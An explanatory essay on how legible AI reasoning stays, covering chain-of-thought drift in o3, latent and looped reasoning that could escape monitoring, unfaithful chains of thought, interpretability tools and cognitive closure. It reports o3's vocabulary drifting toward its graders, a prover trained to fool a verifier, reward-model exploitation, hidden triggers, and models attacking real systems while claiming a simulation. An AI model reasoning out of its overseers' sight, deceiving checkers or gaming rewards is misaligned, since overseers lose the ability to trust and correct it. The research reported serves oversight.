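This explains why long reasoning appears as text, but not why the text should stay in good English. Reasoning models go through a later stage of training called reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers and strengthens whatever led to them. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that this stage treats the chain of thought much like the network's activations, in that nobody supervises it directly and it changes only through its effect on the answer. If a clear chain of thought and a garbled one lead to the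 same correct answer, they get the same reward. So nothing in this stage corrects a drift away from English, though the training doesn't necessarily cause one.

### Odd words in OpenAI's o3

The reasoning text of OpenAI's 2025 model o3 drifted from ordinary English. In an interview that year with Rob Wiblin, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave the example "poly not work, try different", which is terse but clear enough. Other passages are baffling, such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", which a commenter quotes under the LessWrong post *The unintelligibility is ours*. Another commenter notes that "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often in o3's answers to hard science questions as in ordinary web text.

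OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) tracked some of this vocabulary through the part of o3's training that came before any safety training. Words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" were rare at first, but became more common and increasingly referred to whatever was grading or overseeing the model rather than to anything in the task. "Redwood", also the name of an AI safety organisation, came to cover a loose group of ideas about deception, evaluation and alignment. The researchers had to read many transcripts by hand to notice these changes.

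Strings like "disclaim disclaim" seem to have a different origin. One of the researchers who studied o3 wrote in the LessWrong discussion that these strings came mostly from safety training, which trained the chain of thought directly on examples. This training was supposed to improve the model's reasoning, but it seems to have made the reasoning harder to read.

### A disputed study of other models

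In the 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, the researcher Jozdien tested whether other models do this too. One of them, R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, answered 100 graduate-level science questions three times each, without the usual multiple-choice options. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then scored each chain of thought, with higher scores for text that was harder to read. R1 averaged 4.30. R1-Zero, an earlier version, averaged 4.59, and QwQ, a model from Alibaba, averaged 3.78.

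Anyone can download R1, so many companies run it for customers. Jozdien had used a company called Targon. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist repeated the experiment with the same code but used a different company, Novita.

| R1's results | Targon (original) | Novita (repeat) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Chains of thought scoring 5 or more | 34.9% | 0.5% |
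| Chains of thought scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

Nostalgebraist found nothing in the Novita transcripts that was illegible in any meaningful sense. Novita's version also gave better answers, so Targon had probably set the model up badly. Jozdien found this convincing and accepted that the paper did not support some of its claims. GPT-4o may also have marked too much text as illegible, since Jozdien had heard from others that it sometimes did so when text was just hard to follow. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* describes similar problems with reproducing the behaviour in open models and with relying on a language model to detect it.

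To test whether the unreadable passages helped the models, Jozdien also collected 100 answers to each of 100 questions and found very little overall connection between legibility and correctness. Clearer reasoning went with better answers on some questions and worse answers on others. In the Targon data, 42 of the 60 least legible chains of thought ended in a wrong answer. Another researcher gave QwQ complete chains of thought to continue from and found that less legible ones led to correct answers more often, but the effect disappeared after adjusting for length.

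Jozdien points out that the garbled text could still have been useful, because it could have been worse than clear text but better than no text. Researchers could test this by cutting off a chain of thought where it becomes unreadable and checking whether the answers get worse. Nostalgebraist suspected that the answers would not get worse, but had not run the test.

### Filler, shorthand or a private code

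Some strange text is probably filler. Nostalgebraist noticed a model writing the same 14-word phrase 14 times in a row, which would be a very inefficient way to calculate. Reinforcement learning can preserve such filler because it rewards the whole chain of thought when the answer is correct, even the parts that contributed nothing.

Other text looks like shorthand. DeepSeek penalized long chains of thought when training its V3.2 model. *The unintelligibility is ours* shows that the model's writing gets more clipped as it works through logic puzzles. It drops verbs and spaces, shortens "Dog" to "Dg", and occasionally switches to Chinese. The abbreviations don't save tokens, so they don't seem to be the start of a more efficient language. "Dog" is one token and "Dg" is two. One abbreviated passage took 92 tokens, compared with 89 when the words were written out.

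In one example, a model's Chinese contains a typing error, 到 instead of 道. Both are pronounced *dào*, so a person typing phonetically could easily select the wrong one, but a language model doesn't type. The post concludes that these models are imitating people's hurried notes rather than inventing a language. That conclusion is persuasive for this kind of text, though the token counts come from only a few passages.

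It doesn't explain "watchers" and "scoreboard", which gained new meanings during training. The researcher who worked on o3 compares its reasoning before safety training to personal notes whose shorthand has changed over the years until nobody else can read them. People's language can drift only so far because they usually write for other people, but models rewarded only for their answers don't have that limit.

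The participants disagree about whether drift is the normal result of this training. Nostalgebraist has read reasoning from many companies' models, some of them more capable than o3, and found nothing else nearly as strange, which suggests that something peculiar to OpenAI's training caused the drift. The o3 researcher replies that other companies may have trained their models to write clearly. For example, DeepSeek trained R1 on readable human reasoning because R1-Zero's reasoning was often hard to follow, and Anthropic accidentally exposed some of its models' chains of thought to the system that assigned rewards. Outsiders rarely know enough about a model's training to tell which explanation is right.

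There is much less evidence for a private code, in which the text has a systematic meaning that people cannot see. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes a test for one, in which researchers reword the chain of thought without changing its apparent meaning and check whether the model does worse. If it does, its performance depended partly on the exact wording.

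How much people could come to understand depends on which of these explanations applies. If the text is filler, there is nothing in it to learn. If a word's meaning has drifted, readers only need a glossary, which OpenAI's researchers began to compile by reading examples. People might also be able to decipher a private code, but they would first have to notice it.

### What developers report about 2026 models

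The reasoning text of the newest models doesn't seem to be getting steadily stranger. Google DeepMind describes the chain of thought of Gemini 4 Argon as "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation", although it also says the model is harder to monitor than earlier ones. Davies and Bearman recommend that every developer publish a legibility score from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow), assigned by a language model whose ratings researchers have checked against human ones. Google DeepMind already reports something similar, but OpenAI and Anthropic publish other evidence, so readers can't easily compare the three companies.

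Some reasoning still needs translation. When OpenAI published an account of misbehaviour by a group of its AI agents, it printed "plain-language interpretations" next to the agents' original reasoning. According to a finding quoted in the LessWrong discussion, 0.55% of the reasoning tokens from GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in context, so a bilingual reader could probably follow them.

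The bigger change in OpenAI's strongest model is that it writes less reasoning for people to read. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra writes shorter chains of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and more often leaves them empty or nearly empty. Astra can also do far more when it must answer immediately without written reasoning. OpenAI cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute which suggest that the tasks it can do this way may have become about ten times longer, measured by how long a person would need. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides its reasoning in a code within ordinary text.

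### Reasoning in activations instead of words

A model could also reason at length without writing words. Normally, each step produces a long list of activations, which the model uses to choose one token as the new input for the next step. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced a method called Coconut, which skips choosing a token and feeds the activations back in as the next input.

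Reasoning in activations preserves information that a single word would lose. If a puzzle has three promising next moves, a written step usually describes only one of them, but the activations can represent all three at once. Hao and colleagues found that Coconut could explore alternatives in parallel, and that it beat written reasoning on some logic problems that require a lot of search.

The model has to learn this skill gradually. *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) explains that Coconut's training starts with written steps and replaces more and more of them with activations. A related method, SoftThinking, feeds back a weighted mixture of possible words. If the model assigns 60% to "left" and 40% to "right", the next input is 0.6 times the numbers for "left" plus 0.4 times the numbers for "right". A person could still list the words in the mixture and their weights. Coconut's activations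 need not correspond to any words, so there is no text to read or translate.

Researchers have mostly tested these methods on small models. For example, *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studied Coconut and a similar method in models with up to four billion weights. But in September 2026, Kahn reported in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…* that part of Astra uses a related design, the "looped transformer", in which a block of layers receives its own output several times before the model writes a token. Studies suggest that looping can match an ordinary transformer's performance with 50–90% less computing power, so companies have a strong reason to use it.

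In an example from Astral Codex Ten, a four-layer model that goes through its two middle layers three times does eight layers' worth of processing (1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4). If a line of reasoning needs 1,000 layers' worth, a 100-layer model has to write at least nine tokens along the way, but it doesn't have to write any if it loops through all its layers ten times.

Astra seems to be far from that point. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the depth of its computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and that OpenAI limited looping to keep the reasoning legible. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, says looping alone doesn't suppress a chain of thought. Looping may let a model write fewer intermediate steps, but so does making the model larger. Davies and Bearman say nobody has confirmed that any leading model uses an architecture built to reason without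 text.

The main worry is that later models could use more loops. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, warns that the number of loops could be a setting that OpenAI has kept low but could easily raise. Counting loops may also underestimate how much a model can do without text. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* describes designs in which the early loops for one token can read results from the late loops for previous tokens. A long computation could then continue from one token to the next without passing through the text. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a standard measure that companies could use to report how much unwritten reasoning their designs allow.

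For now, training limits how much models can reason in activations instead of words. Human writing gives them many examples of reasoning in words but none of reasoning in activations. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) analyses a looped model that writes one token for every L steps of reasoning. If L is 10, a 1,000-step argument leaves 100 tokens and 900 unwritten states. Ordinary training corrects only the tokens, so the unwritten steps may be hard to learn. The paper suggests supervising a few selected steps, which would make such models easier to train but would leave readers with only part of the argument.

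### Languages that arise between agents

AI agents might also develop languages for communicating with one another. Researchers have studied this in controlled experiments by giving networks a shared task and a set of meaningless symbols. In a 2017 experiment by Satwik Kottur and colleagues, one network saw an object with a colour, a shape and a style, and another had to find out two of those properties by exchanging symbols with it. When the networks had plenty of symbols, they in effect gave each of the 64 possible objects its own symbol, so people could read the code only by memorising the list. When the researchers restricted the symbols and the memory of the network that saw the object, the networks developed something more like a language, with separate symbols for particular colours, shapes and styles.

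Networks that start out using English can drift away from it. Also in 2017, Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook trained two programs on human negotiations, then had them bargain with each other for rewards. Training both at once made their messages diverge from human language, so the researchers updated only one of them. As with chains of thought, the rewards depended on results, not on whether people could read the messages.

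Today's language-model agents already share several human languages, and talking to each other does not normally change their weights, so a new convention lasts only if it is recorded in text that agents reread. An explanation that teaches the convention to a new agent could also help a person understand it. The agents' language would be more likely to drift away from human language if developers repeatedly trained them on their exchanges with each other. The conventions could then become part of the domains that AI systems construct for themselves.

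The best-known claim about agents abandoning human language concerns Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that appeared in January 2026. Carter reports that users registered more than 2.5 million agents there and that some chose not to use English. This is weak evidence of a new language, because the people who set up the agents may have told them what to do, and an agent can avoid English by using Spanish or a simple cipher. Carter says that Moltbook is much closer to "AI slop" than to AI science, and mentions it mainly to illustrate what might happen if agents did research together.

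### Training models to write for a reader

If rewarding only the answer allows legibility to decline, developers can reward legibility as well. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues did this with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A stronger model, the prover, writes solutions in two roles, earning rewards as the "helpful" prover for correct solutions that the verifier accepts and as the "sneaky" prover for incorrect ones that fool it. The verifier then trains on the new solutions, and the cycle repeats. Unlike models in a debate, the two provers don't answer each other.

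During training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues also asked people to check solutions under time pressure. People judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately as training went on, although only the small model had checked solutions during training. This suggests that a weak model can stand in for a human reader, at least on problems this easy.

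OpenAI reported that people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when checking solutions from a model heavily optimised for correct answers as when checking less optimised ones. But one round of the game, which also trains for legibility, improved accuracy only about half as much as training for correctness alone, so a company that wants the highest score has a reason not to use the game.

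The game also made the sneaky prover's bad solutions more convincing, and people became worse at judging them as training progressed. Developers would release only the helpful prover, but the result shows that training can make solutions more convincing without making them easier to check.

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) later asked, in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, whether weaker models can follow a stronger model's chain of thought. They argue that cheap monitoring and cooperation between agents with different abilities both depend on this. If they are right, companies will have a commercial reason to keep reasoning text readable. But a weaker model might learn to follow text that a person cannot, so developers would still need to test it on people.

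### Readable text that is not the reasoning

A model's written reasoning may be clear and still not be what produced its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" Models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a coherent argument each time. At least one argument must have been wrong, and answering yes both times suggests that something other than the arguments determined the answers.

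Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) call this post-hoc rationalisation in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*. They distinguish it from text that conceals information and from meaningless filler that a model writes while it computes the answer internally. Of the three, only the filler would look odd to a reader.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested how often models need the steps they write. For general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary in tests of judging sentiment and solving school mathematics problems. Models trained to reason with reinforcement learning relied on their steps more. Reliance also varied by task, and Grok-4 in reasoning mode needed 1.4% of its steps to judge sentiment but 48% to answer medical questions. An unnecessary step can still be part of a true account,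 just as a person can explain an easy answer they knew at once. Still, these results suggest that a chain of thought is a better guide to how a model reached its answer on hard problems than on easy ones.

OpenAI found a subtler example in Astra. In one test, adding a patient's opinion to a health question changed how often the model gave each answer, but its chain of thought read as if it had reached the answer independently. The text left out the opinion's influence, so clearer writing would not have revealed it.

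## Representations in language models that have no human word

If a chain of thought leaves out what influenced the answer, as Astra's did with the patient's opinion, researchers have to look for that influence in the model's activations. They usually search for concepts they can already name, such as deception or sentiment, but a model might also rely on distinctions that nobody has a word for.

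In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) define a "xeno-representation" as a distinction that a model uses and for which people have no adequate concept. Without one, a model could still be far more capable than people, have strange goals, or produce new ideas that people can understand once they hear them.

### Finding a representation without knowing what it means

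Pierucci and colleagues distinguish identifying a representation from interpreting it. Researchers have identified a representation when they can locate it in the network, reproduce it under the same conditions, and predictably change the model's behaviour by altering it. They have interpreted it when they can say in human terms what distinction it represents. They can do both for some representations, such as a direction in language models' activations that is associated with refusing requests. Removing this direction makes a model refuse much less often, and adding it makes the model refuse more.

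In principle, researchers could find structure in a language model's representations without knowing what those representations are for. Biologists are in a similar position with sperm whales. They have found that the whales combine rhythm, tempo and other features of their calls in structured ways, but they still don't know what most of the calls are for.

A candidate xeno-representation has to meet three criteria:

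1. It appears reliably across a defined range of contexts.
2. Changing it affects the model's computation or behaviour.
3. Attempts to describe it in human terms give weak or inconsistent results, even though the pattern itself is stable.

Pierucci and colleagues recommend comparing each change with a random one of the same size, because any large disturbance can alter a model's output. They also recommend testing candidates on new data, since a search through many patterns will turn up some coincidences.

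The paper proposes a way to look for xeno-representations but gives only hypothetical examples of them. In one example, a feature responds to a deceptive promise, a piece of music that seems about to end but doesn't, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, and a late branch that changes a program's result. A person might call all of these "overturned expectations", but the model could be tracking something more exact.

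Even if researchers found a pattern that met all three criteria, it might have a more ordinary explanation. An unlabelled feature may be noise, a mixture of several familiar concepts, or a single concept that nobody has named yet. The first two criteria help to rule out noise but not a mixture, because a pattern that combines Korean history with unclosed brackets could be stable and affect the output. To check for a mixture, researchers would have to try splitting the pattern into parts.

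The criteria also can't distinguish a concept that people lack from one they could never form. Entropy would have met the third criterion in 1750, because no concept people had then described it. The paper includes a counting argument that possible distinctions outnumber finite descriptions, but Pierucci and colleagues accept that only experiments can show which distinctions a trained model uses.

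### Why searches mostly find familiar concepts

Researchers have found many human concepts inside language models, including truth, location, sentiment and grammatical number. Pierucci and colleagues point out that this is partly because of how researchers search. A probe, for instance, is a simple program that learns to detect a property in a model's activations from examples that someone has labelled with that property. Another method starts from a written description of a personality trait and looks for the activations that go with it. Even when a method needs no labels at the start, researchers often judge it by whether they can label what it finds.

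The familiar results are therefore weak evidence that models contain no unfamiliar concepts, though the bias in the search is not evidence that such concepts exist. Language models learn mostly from human writing, so Pierucci and colleagues expect their concepts to overlap largely with human ones.

They think xeno-representations may be more likely in AI agents that train together, because a signal between agents only has to be useful to the agent that receives it. In one set of experiments they cite, networks that learned to communicate developed stronger representations of the attributes their signals distinguished, and their representations became more alike. But these were ordinary visual attributes, so the experiments show how agents might come to share concepts, not that people would fail to understand those concepts.

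Researchers can also start from the model's behaviour, as Schut and colleagues did with AlphaZero's choice of moves. For language models, the main alternatives to labelled examples are tools designed to translate whatever the activations contain.

### Sparse autoencoders

Experiments with small networks show that a layer can store more concepts than it has activations if the directions for different concepts overlap. Researchers try to separate these concepts with a sparse autoencoder, which learns a long list of directions, called features, and rebuilds each pattern of activations from just a few. It might rebuild the pattern for the word "Seine" as 3 × "Paris" + 2 × "rivers", with some error. Training adjusts the features to keep this error small while using as few as possible at once. Researchers don't choose the features in advance, but label each one after training by reading the passages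 that activate it most.

A common measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

fraction explained = 1 − (average squared error ÷ variance of the activations)

In 2024 Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features to reconstruct the activations of its model Claude 3 Sonnet. Explaining 0% of the variance in the activations would be no better than always guessing their average, and explaining 100% would be a perfect copy. The autoencoders explained at least 65%, usually with fewer than 300 features active at a time, which left up to about a third unexplained.

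A sparse autoencoder can miss an idea that people easily understand. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit the biases of reward models, the programs that score answers during training. A sparse autoencoder trained on general text had features for the model's individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them, pleasing a flawed reward model. The feature was probably missing because the idea was rare in the autoencoder's training data.

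A feature with a clear label can also mislead researchers. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments in which features matched recognisable properties of the input but had little effect on what the model computed. Researchers could easily interpret such a feature and still learn almost nothing from it about why the model behaved as it did.

### Translating activations into English

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which replaces the list of features with ordinary text. It consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The "verbalizer" describes a pattern of activations in a few short paragraphs. The "reconstructor" receives only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the pattern. The difference between the original and the rebuilt pattern measures how much information was lost.

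The verbalizer and the reconstructor first learn from guesses by Claude, which reads passages of text and describes what a language model might be thinking about at the end of each one. This brings the fraction explained to about 0.3–0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that help the reconstructor, which raises the fraction to 0.6–0.8.

In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The NLA's description of the model's activations at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit, before the model had started the next line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description, replacing the rabbit, habit and carrots with a mouse, a house and cheese. They converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then wrote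 a line about a mouse or a house about half the time, though some of these lines were odd.

This might have worked just by making the word "mouse" more likely. A second test avoided that problem. A prompt asked for an odd number but indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model usually gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and applied the difference, the model gave odd numbers more often. The edit didn't mention any particular answer, so it seems to have changed how the model represented the situation.

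NLAs also helped explain why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model replied, and even before any plausible clue such as the word "vodka". The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language.

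However, the descriptions contain many false statements. One description, for a passage about Korean history, named a historical source that the passage didn't mention. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that, for the Opus 4.6 NLA, 64% of claims about a passage's themes were plausible, compared with 28% about people or things and 24% about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across several words and check them with other methods.

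The training does not reward descriptions for being true or even readable. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that only the initial training on Claude's guesses and a penalty for drifting too far keep the text in fluent English. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues left out the initial training, some NLAs wrote garbled text while their scores improved. They found little sign of a hidden code in the finished NLAs, because rewording the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the scores only slightly.

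*How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a harsher test on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba. The researchers trained one NLA in the usual way and started another with guesses that Claude had deliberately made false. The second finished with a score of 0.68, close to the first one's 0.70, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Reinforcement learning also reduced the normal NLA's share of plausible claims from 21% to 7.6%.

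Part of the explanation may be that the descriptions quote the end of the passage correctly. An NLA trained to describe only the last word and its role scored 0.67. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar result for a version that reads the activations for 12 consecutive tokens. That version scored about 0.8, but a reconstructor given only those tokens, with no description, scored 0.64. According to the paper, this is not currently a major problem, because the NLA still performed well on other tests. The Qwen results come from a small model and a small training set, and the Opus NLA's claims were much more often true.

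A score of 0.7 may overstate or understate how much of what a model represents can be translated into English. Some of the score may come from quotations, or from false statements that happen to vary with the input. The descriptions are also at most about 500 tokens long, so the remaining 30% may include translatable content that they left out.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that some information may be "unverbalizable". For example, a model with a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave may be unable to say what the trigger is, although other methods can detect it. But people may still be able to understand information that a model cannot put into words, since the trigger could be an ordinary phrase.

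NLAs may also help researchers notice new concepts as they form. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that an NLA trained on one model works almost as well on lightly retrained versions of it. Researchers could therefore use an NLA to describe how a model's activations changed after further training.

### Words a model is ready to say

A model can work something out without writing it down. Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools, gives the example of asking a model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. To answer "eight", the model first has to identify the animal as a spider, although the word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer.

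Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a way to find such unspoken words, called the Jacobian lens. They measure how a tiny change to the activations in a middle layer would affect the model's final layer, both at the current word and at later ones. They average these effects over 1,000 passages to get a matrix, J. For a pattern of activations h, the lens calculates:

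word scores = W × J × h

Here W is the matrix the model already uses to turn its final activations into a score for each token, and the formula leaves out a rescaling step. The highest-scoring words are those the pattern tends to make the model output, either now or later. Averaging picks out what the model is generally ready to output, rather than what it happens to output in one passage.

In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport. The lens showed "soccer" just before the model said it. When they swapped the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", the model said "rugby". In another experiment, they told the model to think about citrus fruit while copying a sentence about a crooked painting, and the lens showed "orange" and "lemon".

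Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the activations that can be built from a few of these word directions. Typically about 25 of the directions are active at once, and they never account for more than 10% of the variance, but the model needs them for some kinds of thinking. When the researchers removed the strongest ones, the model could still judge whether a text was positive or negative, but its accuracy on questions with an unspoken middle step fell to almost zero.

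The other 90% need not be incomprehensible to humans. The researchers found that only 6–7% of the variance in the activations for each familiar concept was in the J-space, but this part had the most effect on what the model said. When they swapped it for another item's, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest. Many of the features outside the J-space deal with grammar and bookkeeping, such as the length of a line of text, which people can also understand, as the work on line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku showed.

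The lens can only produce single tokens, so it shows "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a document, as two unrelated words. Sometimes its output makes no sense, and Gurnee and colleagues cannot tell whether that is noise, a concept without a single-token name, or something real that they failed to recognise. Anyone with a candidate xeno-representation would have to distinguish between much the same three possibilities.

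*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, written at Anthropic's request, gives an example of a concept that is easier to name in one vocabulary than another. The reviewer and two colleagues applied the lens to Qwen 3.6 27B, whose vocabulary includes many Chinese phrases as single tokens. After the line "the drummer boy marched in line," the lens showed 什么意思, roughly "what meaning", followed by "song" or "poem". This phrase and three similar ones also appeared on crossword clues, wordplay and unclear short sentences, but much less often on Wikipedia articles.

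The model seems to have a representation for "this is ambiguous, so work out what kind of text it is". When the reviewers weakened the directions for these phrases, the model got worse at identifying the context. The result is preliminary, and weakening them may have disrupted the model in some other way. But if the reviewers are right, a similar representation in a model with an English vocabulary could show up in the lens as meaningless words, even though people can explain the representation in a sentence.

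All these translations depend on a connection between activations and words. The reviewer warns that this connection may weaken in models that developers train heavily to reason in activations, like those that use Coconut. If it does, people could lose both the written reasoning and the best tools for replacing it.

### New words for machine concepts

When a language has no word for a concept, people can borrow or invent one. Been Kim (2023), in *Alignment and Interpretability*, gives the example of the Korean word *jeong*, for a feeling stronger than liking someone and weaker than love. The feeling is never romantic and grows slowly. An English speaker can get a rough idea from that description, but Kim says truly understanding the word would require learning a lot about Korean culture.

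In 2025 John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Kim argued that people will need new words to understand AI systems. Existing words can mislead, because what a model treats as a "good" answer may differ from what a person means by "good". A new term for the model's version would make it easier to ask about the difference.

Neologism learning adds a new word to a model's vocabulary. The model receives this word, like any other token, as a list of numbers. Training on examples of a concept changes those numbers and nothing else in the model. People can then use the word in ordinary prompts.

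In later experiments, Hewitt and colleagues created words for concepts such as flattery, short answers and incorrect answers, and asked the model to define them. It defined the word for incorrect answers as answers that were not complete, coherent or meaningful. To test a definition, the researchers put it into a prompt in place of the new word and checked whether the model behaved the same way. Some definitions produced the right behaviour even though they contained words that seemed to a human reader to be unrelated to the concept.

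The researchers chose the examples, so these experiments mostly show that a model can learn a word for a concept people already have. The unrelated words are more interesting because they suggest the model connects some meanings in ways people do not. For a concept nobody understands, researchers would have to choose the examples differently, perhaps by collecting inputs that strongly activate an unlabelled feature. The new word would let people refer to the concept, but they would still need to learn when it applies.

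### Learning from a model and testing what people learned

Models could teach people such concepts through a kind of tutoring that Kim and colleagues call agentic interpretability. Researchers would then test the student on new cases and compare the student's answers with the model's. For example, a student learning the model's standard for a good answer would have to predict how the model would evaluate answers they had not discussed. When researchers can't query the model directly about whether a concept applies, they could measure a practical result instead, such as whether a chess player's rating improves.

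This kind of test matters because explanations can look convincing even when they contain no information about the model. In her talk, Kim described a 2018 experiment on methods that highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly led a network to its answer. Her team replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, which made its answers meaningless, but the highlighted pictures looked almost the same as before.

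Kim and colleagues present a proposal and report no trial with people. The closest human evidence is the AlphaZero study, but the grandmasters in it did not converse with the system. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models as stand-ins for students during development, because human trials are slow, expensive and hard to repeat. Developers would still have to check the results with people, as with the student networks in the AlphaZero study.

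The main objection is that a model's account of itself may be wrong. Kim and colleagues accept this and compare models to native speakers, who use grammar fluently but often cannot explain the rules. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained models to answer questions about another model's activations. Rewording a question could change the accuracy by about ten percentage points. When they asked one of the trained models why the other model had given a particular answer about bypassing electronic locks, it made up an explanation about memorable brand names.

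A more serious case came in 2026, when Anthropic investigated several attacks by its models on real computer systems. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access. According to Pierucci and colleagues, Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation despite strong evidence that it had reached the real internet. Yet clearer evidence did not reliably stop the attacks, so its stated belief may not have been the reason for them. Anthropic warned against inferring what Claude believed from its writing alone. Pierucci and colleagues don't consider this evidence of a xeno-representation, because it could be an ordinary mismatch between what a model writes and what drives its behaviour.

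Kim and colleagues suggest questioning a model while researchers change its activations, as surgeons sometimes talk to patients during brain surgery. If the model's answers indicate that a feature makes it more cautious, the researchers can weaken the feature and see whether its caution changes. Another check is to test the person learning the concept on new cases, since predictions based on an invented explanation should often fail. If people passed such a test on a candidate xeno-representation, and could also explain the concept and use it elsewhere, it would no longer count as a xeno-representation.

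## Whether any idea is beyond humans in principle

No experiment can show that people will never understand a pattern in a model, because someone might find a better explanation later. Philosophers who think some ideas are permanently beyond us have therefore argued from the nature of minds. Most wrote about consciousness or physics, long before large neural networks existed, but their arguments also bear on machine concepts.

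### Arguments for cognitive closure

The philosopher Jerry Fodor (1983), in *Modularity of Mind*, used the term "epistemic boundedness" for the idea that the make-up of the human mind limits which problems people can solve. If people cannot acquire some concepts, they cannot solve any problem that requires them. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which people could in principle solve, from mysteries, which they could not. His example is a rat that can learn many mazes but not one that requires turning at every prime-numbered junction.

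One reply to Fodor is that people can acquire concepts by relying on experts or instruments. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still think about elms, because a botanist can tell which trees are elms. In this sense, a person could acquire any concept whose instances a machine can detect. But a person who has to ask the machine every time cannot predict new cases or say why the concept matters, so acquiring a concept this way doesn't amount to understanding it.

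Colin McGinn's *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989) gives the standard definition of cognitive closure. A type of mind is closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot give it an understanding of that property or theory. Closure depends on the mind. Electrons, for example, are open to people but presumably closed to monkeys, and this doesn't make electrons supernatural or less real.

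McGinn illustrates this with an imaginary mind that can form concepts only by copying what it perceives. It could never think about atoms, so it could never explain the many everyday events that depend on them. It might still notice that those events needed an explanation, and would then be permanently puzzled.

McGinn thinks people are in this position with consciousness. He argues that some natural property of the brain must explain it, but that introspection shows us our experiences without showing how they depend on the brain. He also argues that a full theory would have to explain the experiences of bats, which we cannot imagine because we don't navigate by echoes. He admits that the long history of failure is "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive". His own example of John Locke shows why, since Locke thought in the 17th century that the true science of matter would always be beyond human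 reach, and McGinn accepts that Locke now seems to have been wrong.

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel argued by analogy that other beings might understand things humans never could. People who have a mental age of nine throughout their lives can never understand some truths, and other beings might be as far above us as we are above them. Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, objects that the analogy explains why the idea of a limit is attractive but doesn't answer philosophers' arguments against it.

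Edward gives a different example, in which a child watches a chess player resign because the opponent can force checkmate in four moves. The child knows what a king, a move and checkmate are, but can't follow the explanation, even with a demonstration on the board. Tests show that the child will only ever understand simpler cases. So a mind can have every concept in an explanation and still not understand it. Superior beings could perhaps use our own vocabulary to state truths we could not follow.

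But the child's difficulty looks like a lack of working memory, and a notebook might help. The physicist David Deutsch thinks something similar about every apparent limit on human understanding.

### Whether people are universal explainers

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch responds to the astronomer Martin Rees, who suggested that parts of reality might be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a forum discussion, quotes Deutsch's argument and several objections to it.

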